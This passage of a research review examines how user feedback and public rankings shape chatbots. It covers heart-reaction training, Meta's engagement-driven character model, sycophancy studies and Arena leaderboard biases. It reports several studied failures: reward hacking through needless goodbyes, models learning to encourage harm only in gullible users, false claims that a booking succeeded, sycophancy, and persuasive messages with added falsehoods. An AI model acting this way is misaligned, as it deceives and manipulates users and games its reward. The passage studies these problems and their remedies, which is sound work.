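Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% in the milder version and 16% in the stronger one. These percentages don't mean much, because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary, so the differences between scores are more informative. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer the original chatbot's answer to the milder version's roughly 52% of the time, given a drop of 0.07 points, and to the stronger version's roughly 56% of the time, given a drop of 0.25 points. The researchers considered the milder version a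 healthy balance.

Training on heart reactions mainly changed the chatbot's tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The extra goodbyes are a case of reward hacking. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have received a heart. Training on hearts made goodbyes more common, even when the user wasn't leaving. One user typed gibberish twice and got a goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model, which is a loss for users who haven't finished talking.

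The predicted hearts and the real hearts rose together, unlike the proxy and gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The heart model's predictions of what users would reward were broadly right, but a heart is a poor measure of whether the conversation was useful.

The heart model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. The heart model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones as well, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They suggested counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a goodbye would earn a reward only where it makes sense, but left this for later work.

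### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The stated aim of some products is to keep people talking. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta measured the breadth of engagement, which is roughly how regularly people used the characters during a test, and its depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all.

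Nobody can calculate engagement from a single reply, so Meta needed a proxy for training. In each cycle, it collected recent conversations and asked trained raters to compare how engaging the replies were. It then used the comparisons for RLHF and ran a seven-day A/B test. Models that predicted user signals had a smaller role. Two of them helped select example replies for fine-tuning. One predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and the other predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up.

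Meta went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch and eight after it. Seven of the eight deployed after the launch increased both breadth and depth. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8%. Some of the gains did not come from feedback. For example, letting the characters make pictures on request added 1.7% to breadth in one test.

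However, Version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. Nie and colleagues also report improvements beyond engagement, such as fewer needless refusals and characters that stuck more closely to their descriptions. But week-long tests of how much people use a companion chatbot can't show whether it is good for them.

Version 12 was the exception among the eight. Before each release, Meta calculated how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, where 50% means no difference. Version 12's replies scored higher 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations, which contractors, researchers and content specialists had held with the model. In the A/B test, breadth rose by a negligible 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training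 had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. Versions 11 and 12 both used far more emojis than most, but version 11 was one of the most successful, so emojis alone can't explain version 12's failure.

The reward models' limited accuracy is a reason to expect such failures. The newest one agreed with raters on about 74% of recent comparisons based on saved conversations. When the researchers tested earlier reward models on comparisons collected after their training, agreement was only about 55% to 60%, and for live chats only 50% to 55%, barely better than guessing. A reward model soon goes out of date because conversations change as the chatbot and its users change. In a separate test, training on prompts from conversations with the chatbot's latest version produced 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from older versions.

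After version 12, Meta decided to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%, and to treat a large difference between the two kinds of conversation as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules, and engagement grew again. The 65% ceiling is based on one failure in eight releases, so there is little reason to think that 64% is safe and 66% is not. Still, it makes sense to distrust a very large predicted improvement when the chatbot has just trained on the same predictor.

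### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because they had found several biases in the data. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer and gave none to a clarifying question. A chatbot trained on such data learns to write a long answer straight away when it should ask what the user means. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so flattery scored well.

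The share of thumbs-up also varied with what users were doing. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 8% of replies in romantic role-play and 2% of replies about tax. A reward model could predict thumbs-up fairly well by recognising the activity, without learning anything about which of two tax answers is better. Used as a reward, it might even favour tax advice that sounds like role-play. The reward models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

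Correcting the reward doesn't remove every bad habit. In one experiment, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that using them couldn't increase the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Meta now cleans up the prompts as well.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to the company's post-mortem, quoted in Willison's *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"*, an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the model's sycophancy.

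### When a few users reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what could happen if some users rewarded answers that harm them. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with the users, who rated its answers. The researchers then trained it on the highest-rated conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad ones, and started the next round with the new model. Their training method needs only a good or bad label for each answer, so nobody had to compare two answers.

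They built four settings in which an honest or careful answer would often get a worse rating.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encouraged the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | A conversation that didn't mention the fault | Claimed that the booking had gone through, or discouraged the trip |
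| Deciding whether to try something risky | The good experience that followed the risky choice | Left out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
| Asking about politics | Agreement with their own opinion | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found them in Gemma 2 models too, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so in a further experiment on personal problems, the researchers made only 2% of the users vulnerable. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave the rest sensible advice. It did so even when the text didn't state outright that the vulnerable users were gullible.

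Training on user reactions can reward a model for treating users differently. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 20 approve only of encouragement and 980 only of careful advice. A model that gives everyone careful advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the answer it prefers gets all 1,000. In an A/B test, the developer would see approval rise from 98% to 100% and might well take that as a reason to release the model. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

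One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to stop the harmful advice, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on public safety tests. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse for sycophancy or toxicity than before training.

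The other remedy was a filter, a second AI model that removed conversations it classified as harmful before they could serve as good examples. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, and the filter let these replies through. In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter caught much of the harmful material, but the model still became harmful by training on borderline cases that had passed.

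An obvious objection is that no real people took part. A language model played the users, and the researchers' instructions led it to reward harmful answers. The researchers concede that the risky-choices setting is unrealistic because the harmful choice always turned out pleasantly. They reply that the result needs only a small minority of users who reward harmful answers, that a trial with real people would be costly and possibly unethical, and that Wen and colleagues found similar effects with real raters.

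The reply about a small minority is partly persuasive, since among millions of users some will surely approve of advice that harms them. But the simulated minority did so consistently, and the text contained clues about who they were. Real people are less predictable and may give fainter clues, and the experiment can't show how faint a clue a model could still learn to use. The appeal to Wen and colleagues is weaker than it was in 2024, because the failed replication has cast doubt on their reading results, though not much on their programming results.

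The simulated users' approval was also the only reward, while Meta combined its heart score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. With real users and these other rewards, the visible damage was mostly a change of tone and some needless goodbyes. That is somewhat reassuring, but Han and colleagues reported averages, which would not reveal harm to 2% of users.

### Why people reward agreement

People reward sycophancy in at least some situations. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict that an online community had judged to be their fault, then read advice that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

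Participants rated the approving advice 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted it more. Those who had discussed their own conflict with the chatbot were also 13% more inclined to use it again. The same conversations made them 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after approving advice. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they may not have realised that they were rewarding flattery.

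The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings could come from a dislike of criticism. In the conversations about real conflicts, the chatbot also had only one side's account, and nobody established who was at fault. Some of its disapproval may have been unfair and deserved a low rating.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for the same tendency in data that developers use for training. The researchers took three public sets of human choices and selected conversations in which the user had made a claim. An AI grader judged whether the claim was valid and how far each answer validated it. In a check on 299 answers, the grader agreed with the majority of three people 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often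 people chose the more validating answer than the less validating one.

| User's claim | Anthropic-HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it is harmless, because people should prefer an answer that agrees with them when they are right. The large exception is Chatbot Arena's figure for invalid moral claims. People may be readier to reward validation when the mistaken view is their own. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public judging answers to their own questions, whereas Anthropic's crowd workers imagined that they had written the requests, and the Community Alignment project recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The figure is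 imprecise, though. Some groups have as few as about 100 comparisons, which would put the margin of error well over ten points.

As with other biases in ratings, training can magnify even a weak preference. If ties are left out, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more validating answer 59% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse mathematically how training amplifies such a tendency. Write q for the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user's belief. When training begins, this share changes in proportion to

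q(1 − q) × (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of other answers)

Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average, even if many individual answers don't follow the pattern.

Suppose that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and that every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every other answer. If the KL penalty's weight λ is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4, and the model then agrees 76% of the time. A 59% preference for agreement would correspond to a gap of 0.36 points if two answers differed only in agreement, but they usually differ in other ways too.

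Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from increasing, a penalty on agreement. In the example, the penalty would take 0.2 points off each agreeing answer, and the model would continue to agree 30% of the time. A developer would have to apply it only where the user is wrong, because otherwise it would also discourage agreement with users who are right. Finding those cases requires a person or system that can judge the user's claim, and a thumbs-up from the user doesn't help identify them.

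### How common sycophancy is

Estimates of sycophancy depend heavily on the questions asked and on what counts as sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 family, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts where an online community had unanimously or mostly blamed the writer. The researchers chose those posts because the writer was in the wrong, so the 51% is a failure rate on hard cases, not in everyday use.

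Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in everyday use. The company took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI grader judged sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under pressure, and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

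Pressure from users seems to raise the rate. It was 18% in conversations where the user objected to what Claude had said, twice as high as in the others. Users objected most often about relationships, where Claude also had only the user's account.

The 9% is hardly comparable with Cheng and colleagues' much higher figures. Many of the people who asked Claude for guidance probably had sensible plans, which it could approve without flattering them. The grader was also an older Claude model, so it may apply some of the same standards for reasonable support as the newer models, although Anthropic checked a small number of its grades by hand.

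Chatbots that remember their users may be more sycophantic than they appear in tests without history. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions from invented users, with and without the user's profile just before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised the rate, even when it came from a different invented user, while long neutral text lowered the rate slightly.

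### What users notice and AI graders miss

Training a model to win users' approval is risky, but users' complaints can be very informative. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied the comments people write during a conversation, for instance to point out a mistake. They had an AI model insert four kinds of error into good answers to 500 hard questions, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. One kind of error left out a crucial detail, so that a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, for example, would delete every account. A second model then revised each answer with or without a simulated user's comment. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 comments from real conversations.

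| Share of faults fixed | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Even a bare statement that something was wrong, about as informative as a thumbs-down, helped a little. In a smaller test with inserted errors, it raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and the smaller model's from 49.2% to 59.5%.

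The researchers then took the cases where only the revision that used the comment had fixed the fault, and had a strong AI grader choose the better revision. For real conversations, the grader chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases with the larger model and 54% with the smaller one. In the rest, it chose the answer that still had the fault or called a tie. Revisions made without a comment changed style more and substance less, and style seems to have influenced the grader's choices. A developer who relied on that grader would conclude that users' comments were making answers worse.

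AI graders may also miss the same errors as the models they judge. When the larger model graded answers, it recognised the corrected answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix by itself, and 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with a user's comment.

The results for inserted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations, because the researchers knew what the errors were. For the real conversations, an AI model checked whether each revision had done what the comment asked, and its judgments agreed poorly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for inserted errors). If the user was mistaken, a revision that followed their comment would also count as a fix, even though the grader would be right to reject it. The study also tested only revisions of single answers, so it doesn't show that training on the comments would produce a better model.

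Developers also have to sort the comments before using them. An AI model classified only 48% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Many of the others expressed a personal preference, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. That comment helps a model answer this user, but a model that learned from it to give everyone vegan pasta recipes would be worse.

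Anthropic has used feedback from users to find failures and test new models on them. Anyone who presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in Claude shares the conversation with the company. Anthropic selected some of these conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and had newer models continue them from partway through. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with the assistant's earlier replies. For training, the company wrote artificial conversations about relationships, imitating the ways users pressure Claude. A second copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written principles.

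In the test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

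## Public rankings and reputation scores that feed back

Ratings can form a reputation score, a running total or average that affects how a system is trained, ranked or chosen. A developer may keep the version of a chatbot with the highest average, and customers may pick the model at the top of a public ranking. These choices affect the next round of ratings by changing which answers people see and who is still there to judge them.

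### When unhappy users leave

Suppose 60 users give a chatbot five stars and 40 give it two. The average is (60 × 5 + 40 × 2) / 100 = 3.8. If half of the unhappy users then leave, the average among the remaining users is (60 × 5 + 20 × 2) / 80 = 4.25, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

Their departure also affects which changes the developer makes next. Suppose a new version would get three stars from the unhappy users and an average of 4.5 from the happy ones.

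| Who rates | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 users | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| The 80 who stayed | 4.25 | 4.13 |

If no one had left, the developer would adopt the new version. After the departures, the developer would reject it, which gives the remaining 20 unhappy users another reason to leave. The chatbot's average rating then rises as it increasingly suits a narrower group of people. The numbers are invented, and ratings alone can't show how often this happens to real chatbots, because people who have left no longer rate them.

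### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known public ranking of AI models began as a research project called Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and is now a company called Arena. In June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

On Arena, a visitor compares answers from two unnamed models and can vote for either one, call a tie or mark both as bad. The visitor sees the models' names only after voting. Visitors can also chat with models whose names they can see, but LMArena stated that votes from those chats don't count towards the ranking.

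Arena calculates the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. On Arena's scale, a lead of d points means that the expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 15-point lead means winning 52%. The calculation accounts for each opponent's strength, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly.

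The score measures what visitors prefer. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) points out that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and put only weak pressure on models to be correct, honest or safe.

### Ten equally good variants

Developers can test several variants of an unreleased model on Arena under anonymous labels. If a developer tests ten equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. By publishing that score, the developer gains about 15 points by luck. The gain would be about 6 points with two variants and about 22 with 50.

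A standard error of 10 points is realistic. 1,200 votes give roughly that error when the opponents are evenly matched, and Arena requires at least 1,000 votes for a ranking. Four times as many votes would halve both the standard error and the lucky gain.

Testing several variants also helps a developer find a better one, because real variants differ in quality. If the variants' true scores vary as much as the random error does, the winner of ten scores about 22 points above the average, and half of that lead is due to luck.

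### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few large companies had benefited from this kind of selection. They combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

The researchers found that Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 more on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. Google had ten in the same period, and they found none from academic laboratories. They couldn't see the variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained from choosing among them.

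To test how much selection could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the usual statistical error. This is right, since each score had a standard error of about 11 points, which makes a 17-point gap ordinary. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two scores benefits from ordinary error too.

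The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Those gains require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively, much more than voting error would produce. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That figure is close to the gain from luck alone calculated above. It excludes any gain from real differences between variants, which LMArena regards as a benefit because a good test should help developers find their best model.

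Whether testing many variants and releasing the highest scorer is a benefit depends on what that variant is better at. Meta's experimental Llama 4 model did very well on Arena, but in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this model for human preference. They then added the publicly released version as a separate entry. Willison also criticised the operators' first response to the paper, in which they stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. He pointed out that a company can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

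### Who gets the votes and the prompts

Arena also supplies developers with data. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends it, while a company whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with publicly released weights received 29.7% between them, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

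LMArena disputed the last figure and put the share for open models at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined, since the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%.

The unequal shares arose partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. Under rules LMArena (2025) published that September, a model's chance of appearing rose with its score. A high score therefore brought more prompts and votes, which the developer could use to raise the score further.

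To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI grader, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena fairly objected that the test involved no human votes, although Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard's results have a correlation of 98.6% with Arena's. The added data helped little on other tasks, so the model probably improved mainly by learning what Arena's users ask and like, rather than by becoming better in general.

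LMArena points out that about 70% of the prompts each month are new, so developers can't prepare for exact questions. But a model can answer in a style that voters like without having seen the question before.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Small gaps between models' scores make their order easy to change. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used an approximation to find the most influential votes, removed those, and recalculated the scores exactly.

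| Ranking | Votes removed to change the leader | All votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Web development | 18 | 10,501 |
| Vision | 28 | 29,845 |
| Search | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 |

In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, a GPT-4 model lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets affect the scores most because a result's effect is roughly proportional to how unexpected it is. A loss to a model rated 300 points lower counts for 0.85, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally rated model.

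The finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the top two models were both versions of GPT-4 and practically tied. A customer would have lost almost nothing by choosing the wrong one. Huang and colleagues also chose the most influential votes to remove, and losing two random votes would hardly ever change the order. Still, a company can advertise first place however small its lead. MT-bench's ranking was more robust, perhaps because experts judged the answers to its 80 carefully written questions, though it also compared only six models.

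### False votes

If two votes can decide first place, someone might try to rig the ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones and found that a few hundred could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that changing the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes. Because Arena picks which models answer each prompt, an attacker targeting one model would have to submit tens of thousands of prompts to cast that many votes on it.

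Both teams worked with offline copies and warned the operators in 2024. The simulations show that the scoring method is vulnerable, but not that anyone could get that many votes past the live site's defences. At the time, the operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

The site already limited how often people could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users. After working with the researchers, the operators started adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. They also discard votes when an answer reveals which model wrote it. In September 2025 they began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). This filter also helps against careless voters. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

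### Voters who become harder to please

A score can also fall because the voters have changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that stayed the same throughout. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

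The ranking was much steadier. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, voters rejected both answers more often, but when they chose one, they chose the stronger model's as often as before.

The arrival of new voters can't explain all of this, because individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, probably because better models had raised everyone's expectations. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next, so expectations seem to rise gradually.

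The study has two weaknesses. It identifies voters by internet address, which several people can share, and its data didn't include the prompts. The trend barely changed when the researchers used labels for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty to adjust for harder questions, but the labels may have missed some of the difficulty.

A developer who relies on average ratings can miss progress. Across all of Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes was about the same at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%), although a typical model from the last month would have been expected to beat one from the first month 78% of the time.

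### What online marketplaces can teach

Online marketplaces used reputation scores long before AI developers did. In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden found that average ratings on a freelance marketplace rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. They attribute this to customers' reluctance to harm a worker with a bad rating. Once most ratings are excellent, a merely good one hurts the worker, so customers feel more pressure to give top marks.

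Arena's voters went in the opposite direction, presumably because they feel no sympathy for an anonymous model. Inflation is more plausible where people have grown fond of a particular chatbot, but that is only an analogy.

Herding occurs when people follow earlier ratings. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave some comments on a news site an artificial first vote. A positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote positively and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Later readers offset the artificial negative votes. Because the votes were assigned at random, this is strong evidence of herding in comment ratings. Voters on Arena can't follow the crowd so directly, because they don't know which models they are judging. People rating a chatbot can do so if they see its star rating, but the news site experiment doesn't measure how large the effect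 would be there.

Reviewers also choose whether to review. Chen and colleagues cite studies which found that early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do, and that existing reviews affect whether people post their own. Self-selection also appears on Arena, where the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in the study. Excluding these voters hardly changed the trend in harshness, but they may well care about different questions than most AI users do.

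Fake reviews are a proven problem for hotels. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with Expedia, where only people who had booked could post. Hotels with a stronger motive to cheat had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, and their neighbours had relatively more bad reviews there. For AI rankings, the evidence comes from the offline simulations.

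### Models trained to win an audience

A reputation score does more damage if a model trains on it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each read two messages and chose one. One method trained the models on the messages most of the audience preferred, and a second also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

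The table gives the results of the second method. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether messages contained false product claims or disinformation, and had people check its accuracy.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
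| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The falsehoods were often small. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model wrote 80 in its post. Another model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. The models produced these falsehoods despite instructions to stay truthful.

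In their summary, El and Zou report the changes as relative increases. For example, they describe a rise in social media disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% as a 188.6% increase. They also combine results from different runs. The 6.3% rise in sales comes from the first training method, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from the second. For elections, the gain in votes and the rise in disinformation come from different models.

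Winning and lying are also less closely linked than the title suggests. Qwen's false sales claims increased although its sales barely rose, and Llama won more readers on social media while spreading less disinformation. Some of the harm may therefore come from the training itself rather than the audience's preferences. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate these two causes.

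El and Zou also tested one of the results on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the same rate as the simulated audience. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but the people weren't asked to look for false claims. The experiment also covers only half of the feedback loop, because the audience never found out that a claim was false and never stopped buying.

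### Trying out the remedies

**Randomly sampled raters.** A developer could survey a random sample of everyone who has used the chatbot, including those who left. In the example with 100 users, this would bring the average back to 3.8 if everyone answered. If unhappy users were half as likely to answer as happy ones, the average would again be a misleading 4.25.

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, which brings in people who hadn't come to vote. Their prompts were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. But their votes had two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores, but it still gets no information from people who skip the vote.

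Hiding model names from voters stops a famous company from winning votes on its reputation and makes herding and false votes harder, but it doesn't hide a model's style. Models from the same company probably have an advantage because their answers fit the rest of the conversation. Anonymity also doesn't stop a developer from testing ten variants and publishing one.

Delayed ratings can catch mistakes that come to light only later, such as the false claims of a successful booking in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Users asked for a rating immediately would reward the false claim, while users asked after the trip would know that the booking had failed. But the people who answer weeks later are mostly those who still use the chatbot, so a delay can leave users who quit even more underrepresented.

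Arena's newer ranking of AI agents records what users do next, such as downloading a file, trying again or objecting. These signals need to be interpreted as carefully as votes. Until September 2026, one score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to do well, while one that got things right the first time earned no credit.

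Delay works better against lucky scores. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. In the example of ten equally good variants, the winner's luck should not carry over to the new votes. If the old 1,200 votes still count, 2,000 new ones reduce the lucky gain from 15 points to about 6. Counting only the new votes would remove the gain at once.

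Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to about three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allow developers to test several variants and withdraw them. For an early release, developers must now confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one they will publish. Arena also lists the models it retires, and a model's chance of appearing no longer rises automatically with its score, although Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allowed extra appearances for new and leading models. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies, among others, so stricter rules would apply to some of its own customers.

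**Fixed reference models.** To correct for rising expectations, a developer can keep some old models unchanged and have people judge them alongside the new ones. Chen and colleagues tested this idea. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from votes on other models and subtracted it from that model's own drift. This reduced the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. It was the most direct test of any of these remedies, and the correction worked on votes the researchers hadn't used to calculate it.

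A developer can reserve one set of ratings for checking and never train on it. Arena's votes don't serve this purpose well, because Arena shares conversations with the developers of the unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. Even without training on the reserved ratings, a developer who compares 50 versions on them and keeps the best has optimised for them. To avoid this, the developer would have to choose the version with one group of raters, measure it with another, and use the second result even if it is disappointing.

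## How human evidence is weighed in the decision to release

A disappointing result is hardest to act on when the other results look good. OpenAI faced this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in a trial liked the update, but some expert testers felt something was wrong with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

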